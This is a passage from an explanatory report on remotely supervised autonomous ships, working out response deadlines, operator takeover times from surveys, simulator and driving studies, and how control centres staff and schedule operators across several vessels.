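The automation could assume that any ship it detects might turn towards its own ship at any moment, rather than try to predict what each one will do. The deadline then depends on how far away the nearest ship is and how fast it could close. With the figures from the head-on case, a 6-minute deadline requires clear water for 6 miles around. A 20-minute deadline, which Rødseth and colleagues estimate is long enough for a sleeping crew to respond, requires 13 miles, or about 17 if the other ship might be doing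 25 knots.

Those distances are realistic on an ocean. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* suggests that a 20-minute deadline may be feasible on the open sea, in fair weather and with good long-range radar. Near a busy port there is almost always a ship within 3 or 4 miles, so the same assumption gives a deadline close to zero and someone has to stay at the controls. The designer could relax the assumption by expecting other ships to follow the collision regulations, which would allow longer deadlines but bring back the prediction problem. In the Norwegian simulator experiment, a ferry confused the officers by giving way when it didn't have to.

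Even a worst-case calculation depends on the sensors detecting everything that matters. If the radar detects a small, fast boat only at 4 miles, and the two vessels are closing at 0.5 miles a minute, the operator has 2 minutes, however far away the large ships are.

Typical figures can't replace this analysis. Christensen and colleagues cite survey results from conventional merchant ships in which the time available in hazardous situations averaged several minutes but varied widely. Some situations could still allow only one minute, and the deadline has to cover those too.

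The automation could also recalculate its deadline continually, just as the collision-avoidance planners that Christensen and colleagues describe simulate the options again at every step. The operator would then gain time if the other ship turned away, and the automation could start the fallback sooner if that ship turned closer.

Recalculating the deadline helps keep the fallback on time, but it can't give the operator back time that has already passed. An operator might be told that there are 6 minutes and, 2 minutes later, that only 1 is left. The real deadline was 3 minutes, and an operator who planned on 6 may still be on the way to the controls. The first estimate therefore has to be a worst case, cautious enough that later updates will normally only lengthen it.

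The third reply, probably the most practical, is to limit where the ship may sail without someone at the controls. The B0 | BZERO voyage plan that Yildiz and colleagues analysed covers only the open sea, where a worst-case deadline can still be long enough to be useful. Rødseth and colleagues think new regulations, or systems for ships to exchange information, could eventually make encounters easier to predict.

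Other projects are instead restricted to defined areas in fairly sheltered national waters. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* gives as examples the Yara Birkeland, a Norwegian container ship, and the vessels of the company ASKO. Sheltered water doesn't offer 13 clear miles, so distance alone can't give these ships a long deadline. But sensors on land are practical on a fixed route. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest using them in the calculation, which could let the automation account for a vessel behind a headland before the ship's own radar can detect it.

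## How long operators take to regain control

A response deadline of 6 or 20 minutes is useful only if the operator can be ready before it runs out. Few researchers have measured how long this takes on autonomous ships, so any estimate has to combine what ships' masters remember about calls to the bridge, a few small trials in simulated control centres, and a much larger number of experiments with car drivers.

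### Why people who only monitor lose track

Steering a ship by hand keeps an officer's knowledge of the traffic and weather fairly current, because the officer changes course, sees how the ship responds and adjusts. When automation steers and the officer only watches, that knowledge isn't needed until something goes wrong, and it gradually goes out of date. Human factors researchers call this being *out of the loop*. People in this state are slow to realise that they need to intervene, and they perform worse when they do.

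Watching is also tiring. In 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock and noted each time it skipped a second. Their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour, according to Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis on control centres for autonomous ships. In a more recent study of remote ship operators, sleepiness rose for about an hour and a half during day work and two hours during night work, then levelled off.

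More reliable automation makes the problem worse, because people watch a system closely if it fails every few minutes but see little point in checking one that fails once a year. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) call this the "automation conundrum", a term they take from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Arholm cites experiments in which people caught fewer failures as the automation became more reliable. In a maritime test with 12 participants, only one of those without specific training noticed a fault that triggered no alarm.

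Operators' skills also decline. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The automation also does the everyday work that would have kept that person in practice. When a ship that has steered itself across the ocean requests help in confusing traffic, the officer has to take over after weeks without practice.

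An operator who receives a request to intervene does not have to spot the failure, but may know almost nothing about the situation when the alert arrives, even if they were looking at the screen. It is safer to assume that they know nothing, so the response time has to include the time they need to understand the whole situation.

### Masters called to the bridge

Crewed ships already have something similar to a request to intervene. When a junior officer on watch is unsure what to do, they call the master, who may be in an office or asleep in a cabin. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that, from the master's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until the call. The master then has to get to the bridge, find out what is wrong and take control, usually without knowing how urgent the problem is.

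The researchers sent an online questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 master mariners filled it in. Of these, 38 had received at least one emergency call, with an average of about 11 over their careers. The most common reasons were a threat of collision (44%), technical faults (25%), heavy traffic (21%) and bad weather (14%). Much the same problems would trigger a request to intervene on an autonomous ship.

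The masters estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. They also recalled two particular calls and estimated the *time budget* for each, the time between the call and the last moment when their help would have been useful.

| Type of call | Average time to be ready | Longest answer | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | 10 min | – |
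| Routine calls in general | 6.1 min | 30 min | – |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | – | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | – | 8.1 min |

On average, the masters were ready with 5 to 7 minutes to spare, but some are much slower. A master who needs 10 minutes in an emergency that allows 8.1 is ready almost 2 minutes too late. Nine of the 47 said they could be ready in 5 minutes, and Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles in that time. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap closes by 3 nautical miles.

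The masters took about as long to respond to their most stressful call as to their most recent one, although they had 2 minutes less to respond to the stressful one. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the officer on watch has no time to explain everything, so the master comes as fast as possible and judges the urgency on arrival. This can't fully explain the result, because the same masters allow themselves twice as long for a routine call, so they must get some idea of the urgency from the call itself. An operator who mistakes an urgent request to intervene for a routine one might take as long as the masters allow for a routine call, which is 6.1 minutes on average and 30 at the extreme.

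Experienced masters were no faster. The correlation between experience and the estimated time was −0.007, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Experience may still improve the decisions they make afterwards. Saghafian and colleagues cite a study of remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and handling several alarms at once.

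#### A colleague's explanation compared with an alarm

The survey also asked how well the handover went. For the most stressful calls, 37 masters rated both the officer who called them and the alarms on the bridge:

| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on watch | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Bridge alarms and messages | 18 | 8 | 11 |

An officer can tell the master that the fishing boat to port has changed course twice and isn't answering the radio, then stay on the bridge to answer questions. On an autonomous ship with nobody on the bridge, the operator would have only the automation's information, at least at first, and an alarm usually indicates only that a limit has been crossed. The masters' times may therefore underestimate how long an operator would need, unless the ship's alerts explain the situation much better than today's alarms do.

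#### What the masters' figures leave uncertain

These times are estimates from memory, and people are poor at remembering how long something took under stress. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and not representative, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The answers also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. The masters who named fire among the most stressful calls hadn't mentioned it when asked about the usual reasons for a call. The general estimates probably reflect familiar problems, and an unfamiliar one might take longer to understand.

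The main difficulty in applying the survey's times to remote operators is that they probably include the walk to the bridge. The survey asked for the time to reach the bridge and gain situational awareness together. One sentence in the paper's discussion suggests that the answers leave out the walk, but that seems inconsistent with the question. The survey didn't separate the two parts, so we can't subtract the walk to estimate the time for an operator already at a workstation. Understanding the situation would take a master 1.9 of the 2.9 minutes if the walk took 1 minute, but only 0.9 if it took 2.

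### Delays in a control centre ashore

Control centres have other delays besides the walk. Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, observed some of them in the MUNIN project, where four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked in a prototype control centre for two days. Each operator monitored six simulated ships. Each ship had a dashboard of nine panels, each with a coloured flag, so an operator had 54 flags to watch. Green meant normal, yellow meant the operator should pay attention, and red meant immediate action was needed.

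The participants went through five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, another ship that broke the collision regulations, and a precise manoeuvre to meet a crew coming on board. Things went wrong at almost every step between the problem and the response:

- **The alarm came late or not at all.** Poorly chosen thresholds delayed some alarms, and sometimes the system gave none when it should have.
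- **The operator didn't notice it.** One operator missed an alarm while concentrating on other tasks. Another participant thought they would probably miss alarms that made no sound.
- **The urgency wasn't clear.** Participants couldn't feel the waves or hear the engines, and they asked for cameras and sound from the ship to check what the screen told them.
- **The operator called for help late.** In the collision scenario, the operator first tried to solve the problem alone, and later admitted, "I called the captain late".

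Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects decisions to become harder for remote operators in general, because they lose physical cues such as waves and engine noise and depend on what the technology shows them.

The late call to the captain affects the response time most. In the MUNIN centre, the operator noticed the alarm, a supervisor called in help, and the captain made the final decision. The captain had no part in the monitoring and had to learn about the situation from other people's explanations and shared screens, so two people had to understand the same situation one after the other. Suppose the operator investigates for 2 minutes before asking for the captain, who then needs 3 minutes. The ship waits 5 minutes for a decision, but a company that times only its operators would record 2.

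Man and colleagues looked for the causes of delay but didn't time the delays. They also acknowledge that some of the software was unfinished and that participants had only about an hour of individual instruction and practice on it. Better software and more training would probably remove some of the delays, but the chain of command would still add time. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, a later simulator study with six participants, found that human factors problems could remain even in a system made of parts its designers assumed to be reliable.

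### More ships and less time

MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator was a planning assumption. According to Arholm, the project suggested that an operator actively monitor each ship in turn for 5 minutes, then passively monitor all six for 30 minutes. On that schedule, an operator could go 55 minutes without looking closely at a particular ship. Arholm notes that the project's report marked the results as inconclusive and didn't explain how the project arrived at the number or the schedule.

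Arholm gave 13 people with navigation experience one, three or six simulated ships to supervise. The groups with three and six ships felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than the group with one. Each group had only four or five people, so one unusual participant could shift the result. People's sense of their own awareness also isn't always accurate, as the Norwegian simulator experiment showed.

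Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran a larger experiment, in which 32 participants supervised simulated ferries from a control centre on land. Each participant dealt with two events. The first was a handover, where the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them. The second was an operator-initiated takeover, with no alert. The researchers varied five conditions:

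| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or video gamers | Neither group did better than the other |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | More effect on boredom than on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

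The result on available time is the most relevant to a response deadline. Participants could make use of the extra 40 seconds, so 20 seconds was too short for at least some of them to do their best. The experiment does not show whether 60 seconds was enough, because it did not test a longer time. One minute is also the rough figure that Rødseth and colleagues suggest for someone who is awake and doing another task. An operator with three ships and no decision support may well need more.

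Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so each combination probably had one person. Each row of the table then compares 16 people with 16 others. That is enough to detect a large effect, but results for combinations of conditions are much less reliable. For example, only eight people would have been gamers with three ships. This may be why the findings changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), reported an advantage for gamers in some combinations, and an effect of monitoring time when participants were under time pressure. The effects of more ships, less time and no decision support appear in both versions, so they are safer to rely on.

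Everyone did the handover first, so any difference between the two events could come from practice as well as from the missing alert. The raw data are open, and Veitch (2023) notes that researchers can use them to measure reaction times as well as performance. A company could use the data as a starting point for operators who are already at their workstations, but they don't cover operators who have left the room.

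Christensen and colleagues moved from the simulator to a sea trial, in which five participants took control of a real autonomous vessel. Participants had to imagine being a captain ashore supervising ten ferries, one of which had a problem. Like the MUNIN participants, they thought aloud as they worked. Thinking aloud is a good way to learn what confuses people, but it can slow them down, so trials of this kind are poorly suited to measuring takeover time.

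### What the car experiments measure

Car researchers have timed far more takeovers than ship researchers have. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers define takeover time differently. It usually runs from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate action, typically turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

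Car drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to regain control in a meta-analysis of 520 cases that Liang and colleagues cite. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the drivers, the situation and what the drivers were doing beforehand. Takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars were quicker, averaging 1.14 seconds, probably because the test drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

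Within a given study, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In one experiment that gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, half did so within 3.5 seconds, but the slowest needed 6.7 seconds.

#### Hands return before understanding does

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, and in two studies that Liang and colleagues cite, the time this took hardly changed with the difficulty of the situation. Understanding the situation takes longer. In one early study, drivers who had 7 seconds to take over, the most common choice in experiments, still had low situational awareness. Saghafian and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 seconds for people to recover from another task before taking control of an automated vehicle, which is ten times the average takeover time. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different experiments and measure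 different things, but it suggests that many drivers start steering before they fully understand the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes the first seconds after a driver resumes control as a time of increased risk because the driver's mental state is still changing quickly.

A fast takeover can still be a poor one. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) assessed speed and quality separately in a driving simulator. Fifty-seven drivers had to take over seven seconds before they would have hit an accident ahead, in three levels of traffic and with three memory tasks of increasing difficulty. In the 466 takeovers left after faulty runs were removed, drivers with better situational awareness responded faster, especially in their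 reflex-like reactions. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on *spare capacity*, the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. A driver may know where the other cars are and still handle the takeover badly because there is too much to do at once.

#### People take longer when they have longer

Takeover time also depends on how much time the driver gets. The review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint includes an experiment from 2024 that tested four time budgets:

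| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers given 11 seconds to take over responded about 1.4 seconds later than drivers given 3, but still had far more time left. In another experiment, however, drivers given 7.5 seconds responded slightly faster than drivers given 4.5. Generally, people with more time take over later but drive better afterwards, while people with very little time tend to overreact.

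The benefit of an earlier request levels off and can eventually reverse. If a request comes long before anything visible happens, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Based on their experiments, researchers mostly recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The reviewers calculated that drivers take over in 2.65 seconds on average, and that the recommended budgets exceed this by an average of 6 seconds. Drivers therefore need most of the recommended time after they have touched the controls.

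Heavy traffic also slows takeovers. Young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Older drivers in the same experiment were no slower than young ones, but a different experiment found that they were.

### What applies to ships

Drivers' takeover times don't apply to ships, because a driver is already in the seat with the road in view. Neither 2.7 nor 27 seconds is a reasonable estimate for an officer in bed or an operator ashore. The masters' averages of 3 to 6 minutes are much less reliable measurements, but they describe a more similar task.

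The difference between taking the controls and being ready to act does apply to ships. In the Norwegian simulator experiment, many of the officers intervened soon after they reached the bridge, the quickest in only 15 seconds. Some who took control when they did not need to said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre sooner. An officer with minutes to spare rarely needs to act that fast, but may still do so. If a control centre records only when operators take control, its figures may look good because operators are acting before they understand the situation. The centre also needs a way to observe when an operator is ready to act.

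There is no standard way yet to measure how long operators take to regain control. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) reviews how researchers have measured remote operators' situational awareness, as a step towards standardised tests. Until those exist, "response times" from different ship studies may be no more comparable than the time drivers take to put a hand on the wheel and the time they take to turn it deliberately.

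The effect of traffic is likely to be at least as strong at sea. Automation often issues a request to intervene because the traffic has become too complicated, so operators will tend to get requests when the situation takes longest to understand. Response times measured in quiet scenarios would then underestimate the time operators need for the most important requests.

A response time should be read together with the time budget of the trial, because participants who have 60 seconds will probably hurry and respond sooner than operators who know they have 10 minutes. The masters' answers fit this pattern, with 2.9 minutes for emergencies and 6.1 for routine calls. It is less clear whether operators at sea would dismiss an early request as a false alarm, as drivers sometimes do, because the longest budgets in the car experiments were about a minute, while a ship might call its officer 20 minutes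 ahead.

The biggest difference between these experiments and real operations may be how long people have gone without being in control. In the experiment with 57 drivers, the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each run, and every driver completed nine runs. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), an experimenter told drivers to start another task about a minute before the request, and a countdown then showed how much of their 4, 8 or 12 seconds remained. Both groups of drivers had barely stopped driving and knew that a request was coming. The ferry operators in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues monitored for half an hour at most, and remote operators in the day-and-night comparison took longer than that to reach their sleepiest. An officer on a ship with an unattended bridge might go six hours without a request and be asleep when one arrives. The closest evidence for that situation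 is still what 47 masters remember about getting to the bridge, and some of them recalled needing 10 minutes even in an emergency.

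## Setting the maximum response time and checking it against the deadline

A company that wants to run an autonomous ship has to set a maximum response time with the evidence it has, without waiting for better studies. It then has to check that the automation can keep the ship safe for longer than that.

### Timing each part of the response

If the company breaks the response into parts, it can see which ones it could shorten. The table does this for a remote operator who is on a break in the room next to the control room when a request to intervene arrives. The times are invented, and "slow" means a time that the operator exceeds on 1 occasion in 20.

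| Part of the response | Average (min:s) | Slow (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 0:15 | 1:00 |
| Reaching the controls | 1:00 | 2:00 |
| Understanding the situation | 2:00 | 4:00 |
| Deciding what to do | 0:45 | 1:35 |
| **Sum** | **4:00** | **8:35** |

The sum of the averages is far too low to use as a maximum, because the operator will need more than 4 minutes for roughly half of all requests. The sum of the slow times is probably too high, because it assumes that the operator is slow at all four parts of the same request. If the parts vary independently, that happens about once in 160,000 requests.

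For independent parts, a better estimate takes the margin between average and slow for each part, squares the margins, adds them and takes the square root (here in minutes):

slow total ≈ 4 + √(0.75² + 1² + 2² + 0.83²) = 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 minutes

This is only approximate, because the formula assumes that times vary evenly around the average, but response times tend to have a long tail on the slow side. The parts also aren't really independent. A tired operator is likely to be slow at all of them, and crowded traffic makes it harder both to understand a situation and to decide what to do. If the parts always ran slow together, 8:35 would be the right total. The true figure is probably between the formula's result and 8:35, and a company that has never timed a whole response should start from 8:35.

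Taking control, which took 15 seconds in the fishing-ground example, and sending commands over the link to the ship come on top of the maximum response time. Both still have to fit in before the deadline:

T_DL > T_MR + time to take control + link delay

The delay added by the link depends on whether outages are counted as well as the usual lag. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) reports on visits and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mainly in Nordic ferry operations. Remote pilotage specialists told the researchers that a lag of more than about one second may be unacceptable during time-critical manoeuvres. One second is negligible against a deadline of several minutes, but an outage can last much longer, and the researchers saw a connection drop during a visit to a remote operations centre. For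 the deadline check, the company should therefore enter the longest outage it is prepared to tolerate, perhaps 30 seconds, rather than the usual lag.

### What "maximum" should mean

No one can measure the longest time an operator will ever need, because a later response could always be slower. The company therefore has to choose a maximum response time that operators will exceed only rarely, and decide how rarely. The table assumes a ship that sends one request a day.

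| T_MR set at | Share of responses that take longer | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The average | About half | About 180 |
| The 95th percentile | 1 in 20 | About 18 |
| The 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 3 or 4 |
| An absolute limit | None, if the limit is real | None |

A late response doesn't necessarily cause an accident. If the deadline is comfortably longer than the maximum response time, a late operator may still arrive before it, and if the operator misses the deadline, the ship goes into its fallback state. The right percentile therefore depends on how dependable the fallback is. Suppose the fallback fails once in 100 attempts. With T_MR at the 95th percentile and a deadline only just longer, a late operator and a failed fallback could coincide about once in five and a half years. At the 99th percentile, it would be about once in 27 years. A ship that can safely stop in open water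 can tolerate more late responses than one that would have to stop in a busy channel.

In the survey of 47 masters, the average answer for an emergency was 2.9 minutes, but nine masters said 5 minutes and at least one said 10. If a company used the average as its maximum response time, it would have to expect at least a fifth of these masters to respond late.

Even the longest answer, 10 minutes, isn't an absolute limit. Another master from the same population would have had roughly a 1 in 48 chance of giving a longer one, so 10 minutes is closer to a 98th percentile. That is probably still optimistic, because each master gave a single estimate, presumably with a fairly typical emergency in mind. The answers show how masters differ from one another, but we can learn little from them about how much the same master varies from call to call. Someone who usually needs 4 minutes might need 12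 after three nights of poor sleep.

### Degrees of human control

The maximum response time changes whenever the operator goes for a break or to bed, so it has to be tied to what the operator is doing. Rødseth and colleagues define four degrees of human control for this purpose:

| Degree of human control | Maximum response time | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| 3: Continuous | About 0 | At the controls |
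| 2: Discontinuous | More than about 1 minute | Awake, doing another task |
| 1: Available | More than about 20 minutes | Asleep, and has to get to the controls |
| 0: None | Infinite | No operator |

These degrees are paired with the degrees of automation, but some pairs are impossible. For example, low automation with a sleeping crew would leave nobody steering.

The degrees are too coarse for checking a deadline. The degree "more than about 1 minute" covers response times up to about 20 minutes, so it includes both an operator who needs 5 minutes and one who needs 15. With a deadline of 6 minutes, only the first would be ready in time.

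It is also doubtful whether 1 minute is realistic for someone in a control centre. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, by two of the same researchers, is even more optimistic and says a remote operator can very likely take over safely less than a minute after the alert. The argument relies partly on an experiment in which seven seconds seemed enough for car drivers. It also assumes a centre like the one planned in MUNIN, with back-office operators who take on any incident that the first operator can't quickly correct.

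However, the masters needed about 3 minutes on average, including the walk to the bridge. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023), a human factors researcher who worked on MUNIN, asks whether the time should be "six seconds or six minutes". Porathe thinks seconds are feasible for a watch officer who has been following the situation from the bridge. Minutes are more likely for an operator who has been busy with another ship for some time. Until someone has timed operators in a working centre, minutes are the safer assumption.

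### Operator readiness levels

A more precise approach is to have operators declare their state and to set a maximum response time for each state. Porathe calls these states *operator readiness levels*, and takes an example list of them from an earlier concept paper, Porathe (2020), in *Human Factors, autonomous ships and constrained coastal navigation*. The automation receives the current level, so it can work out how early it has to call the operator. Ships' engine rooms already have a similar arrangement. Wróbel and colleagues point out that on ships with unattended machinery spaces, the duty engineer can rest in their quarters while on watch.

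The levels and times below are invented. The last column applies them to the head-on example, where the two ships close at 0.5 nautical miles a minute and the fallback has to start when they are 3 miles apart:

distance at request = 3 + 0.5 × T_MR

| Readiness level | T_MR | Request needed at |
|---|---|---|
| At the controls, following this ship | 1 min | 3.5 miles |
| At a workstation, supervising several ships | 5 min | 5.5 miles |
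| On a break next door | 9 min | 7.5 miles |
| Asleep, on call | 20 min | 13 miles |

When the operator leaves the workstation for a break, the automation has to start calling them at 7.5 miles from another ship instead of 5.5. If its radar can't reliably detect other ships that far away, the operator can't take the break until a colleague takes over.

A wrong declaration is worse than none, because if the system records the operator as at the workstation when they are next door, the automation will allow 5 minutes for someone who may need 9. The centre shouldn't depend on operators remembering to change their status each time they stand up. A workstation could, for example, prompt for a key press every few minutes and lower the readiness level if nobody responds.

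The lowest of these levels may not be allowed. IMO wants the people responsible for a ship to "always be able and prepared to take over" from its autonomous functions. Read strictly, this rules out a sleeping operator, but a looser reading allows one if the automation wakes them with ample time to take over. A company that plans to let its whole crew sleep should settle this with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, before it calculates a maximum response time.

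#### Planning a shift

Readiness levels also help with planning the working day. MUNIN's six ships per operator applied to the open ocean. Porathe describes fewer ships in complicated waters and probably only one during mooring, and suggests mixing these tasks within each shift so that nobody spends eight hours on port entrances or on empty sea. A shift could look like this:

| Time | Task | Readiness level |
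|---|---|---|
| 08:00–10:00 | Six ships on the open ocean | At a workstation |
| 10:00–11:00 | One ship entering port | At the controls |
| 11:00–12:00 | Break, on call for colleagues | Next door |
| 12:00–14:00 | Two ships in coastal traffic | At a workstation |
| 14:00–16:00 | Six ships on the open ocean | At a workstation |

The company can plan much of this because it knows the routes and roughly how much traffic to expect. The variety may also reduce boredom, and IMO asks for watchkeeping duties that keep operators attentive.

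The changeovers are the weak points. At 10:00, the operator has to pass six ships to a colleague who doesn't know them yet. IMO wants remote operators to have enough time to establish situational awareness before they take responsibility for a watch. At 3 minutes per ship, about what the masters needed, the handover occupies both people for 18 minutes, so the colleague has to start well before 10:00.

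### Comparing the response time with the deadline

In the head-on example, a request at 6 miles gives a response deadline of 6 minutes. Here are four response times from the masters' survey, checked against it:

| Response time | T_MR | Time to spare | Distance between the ships when the master is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in an emergency | 2.9 min | 3.1 min | 4.6 miles |
| Answer of nine masters | 5 min | 1 min | 3.5 miles |
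| Average for a routine call | 6.1 min | −0.1 min | Just under 3 miles |
| Longest in an emergency | 10 min | −4 min | 1 mile |

The average response takes half the time allowed, but the longest misses the deadline by a wide margin. By the time the slowest master is ready, the fallback should have been running for 4 minutes. Without a fallback, the ships would then be 1 mile apart, and the master needed to start turning when they were 2 miles apart.

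So the same ship in the same encounter counts as safe or unsafe depending on what the company means by "maximum". Anyone judging a deadline should ask about this first, because a documented response time of 3 minutes may be an average that isn't labelled as one.

To allow for a master who needs 10 minutes, the automation has to send the request earlier:

distance at request = 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 miles

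A distance of 8 miles leaves no margin. Adding 15 seconds to take control and 30 seconds for a link outage increases the distance to about 8.4 miles.

A fixed distance works for only one closing speed, though. If the other ship is doing 25 knots instead of 15, the fallback has to start at 4 miles, and a request at 8 miles again leaves the master only 6 minutes. It is better to set the trigger as a time before the ships would meet. The fallback has to start 6 minutes before then at either speed, so a request at 16 minutes gives the master 10 minutes to respond.

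The longer the operator needs to respond, the less the automation can do by itself. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* introduces the term *constrained autonomy domain* for the part of the operational design domain in which there is still time to fetch the operator. This part shrinks accordingly. The automation in the example may be able to steer with another ship 7 miles ahead, but if its operator needs 10 minutes, it must already have called the operator by that point.

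Some ships won't be able to detect the other vessel at 8 miles. The company can then keep the operator at a workstation, where a response time of 5 minutes meets the original deadline. It can also have the ship sail more slowly where such encounters are likely. At 5 knots instead of 15, the ships close at a third of a mile a minute. Even if the fallback still has to start at 3 miles, a request at 6 miles then leaves 9 minutes, which is a minute less than the slowest master needs.

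### When two ships call at once

So far, we have assumed that the operator has nothing more important to do. An operator supervising several ships may already be dealing with one when another sends a request to intervene.

Suppose two ships in the same head-on situation call at the same moment, and each needs an operator within 6 minutes. The first takes 4 minutes to deal with, from its request until the operator can leave it. The operator then turns to the second ship and needs the average 2.9 minutes to get ready:

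4 + 2.9 = 6.9 minutes

The second ship misses its deadline by almost a minute, although the operator was as quick as an average master both times. If n ships can call at once and each takes H minutes to deal with, the condition for the last one is:

T_DL > (n − 1) × H + T_MR

With two ships, the automation would have to send its request at about 6.5 miles. With six, the last ship waits 22.9 minutes, so the automation would have to send the request at about 14.5 miles.

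Four minutes is also an optimistic assumption. The ships in the example would meet 12 minutes after the request, and an operator who has just turned one of them away would probably want to watch until the other ship is clear. The second ship would then wait about 15 minutes.

#### How often it happens

Imagine that one workstation supervises six ships around the clock, and each sends one request every 8 hours at random. When a ship calls, the chance that the operator is busy with one of the other five is about 4%:

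5 × 4 minutes ÷ 480 minutes ≈ 0.04

With 18 requests a day, that means about three overlaps every four days. Most are harmless because the first request is nearly finished when the second arrives. With a 6-minute deadline and average response times, the second response would be late only if its request arrived within 0.9 minutes of the first. That would happen about once every six days per workstation, which is a lot for a company with a large fleet.

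The real figure could be higher, because requests don't arrive at random. Ships in the same area run into the same fog, and ships with the same software may reach their limits in the same conditions. A failure in the satellite link or at the centre could affect all six at once. IMO asks centres to classify abnormal situations that concern more than one ship as alarms, apparently with such cases in mind.

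Mariners and other experts told Man and Persson about a risk of switching between ships, the *carryover effect*, in which an operator transfers an assumption about one ship to another, such as which side the traffic is on. The 2.9 minutes came from masters who had only one ship to think about. An operator still thinking about another ship's traffic may need longer, or may feel ready too soon.

#### What a centre can do about it

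The simplest improvement is to answer the most urgent request first. If one ship has 20 minutes left and another has 6, the operator should start with the ship that has 6, even if it called later. The IMO wants alert systems to let people judge how urgent each alert is when there are several. Answering in order of urgency doesn't help if both ships have 6 minutes left.

Giving each operator fewer ships quickly reduces the overlaps. With two ships instead of six, the chance that the operator is busy when a ship calls drops from about 4% to less than 1%. It reaches zero only when each operator has one ship, which removes much of the economic case for a shared centre. One company that runs a centre told Man and Persson that its business model depended largely on saving crew costs, which it put at 50 to 60% of operating costs on short routes.

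A group of operators can also share a group of ships. One of the companies in the same study envisaged two navigators and one engineer for four to six ships. If both navigators can respond to calls from any ship, two ships can call at once without either having to wait. If each navigator has three ships of their own, two calls may reach one navigator while the other has nothing to do. But sharing means each navigator has to keep up with twice as many ships, so they may take longer to understand the situation each time they respond.

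Another centre has a backup operator who takes over the rest of the fleet whenever someone is occupied with a critical event. The participants thought this could become fragile with more ships, presumably because the backup can be busy too. The backup also has a maximum response time. Someone on a break next door may need 9 minutes, which is too long for a ship with a 6-minute deadline. Calling the backup as soon as the first ship sends a request would help, because the backup would already be seated if a second ship sent one. The workstations need to support this handover, and IMO asks that an operator be able to delegate the alerts of selected ships to another station.

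The planners can also keep ships from reaching difficult waters at the same time. If two ships are both due at a strait in six hours, one of them can arrive 20 minutes later by slowing from 15 knots to about 14.2. This works well for requests already in the voyage plan, but not for unexpected ones, such as those caused by a broken radar. Staggering arrivals is also harder with ferries. The crossings that Man and Persson describe often take 10 to 30 minutes with tight turnarounds, so a centre with several ferries has an arrival every few minutes and little slack in the timetable.

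#### The staffing plan

Under paragraph 5.9.4 of the IMO code, a centre that operates several ships needs a minimum safe manning document for each ship, which sets out the people required to operate it. The centre also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks across all its ships. Every flag state that issued one of the manning documents must approve the plan.

Six manning documents could each require one qualified operator, and the same person could be counted for all six. Only the master plan, which covers the whole centre, shows that this person can't fill all six roles at once.

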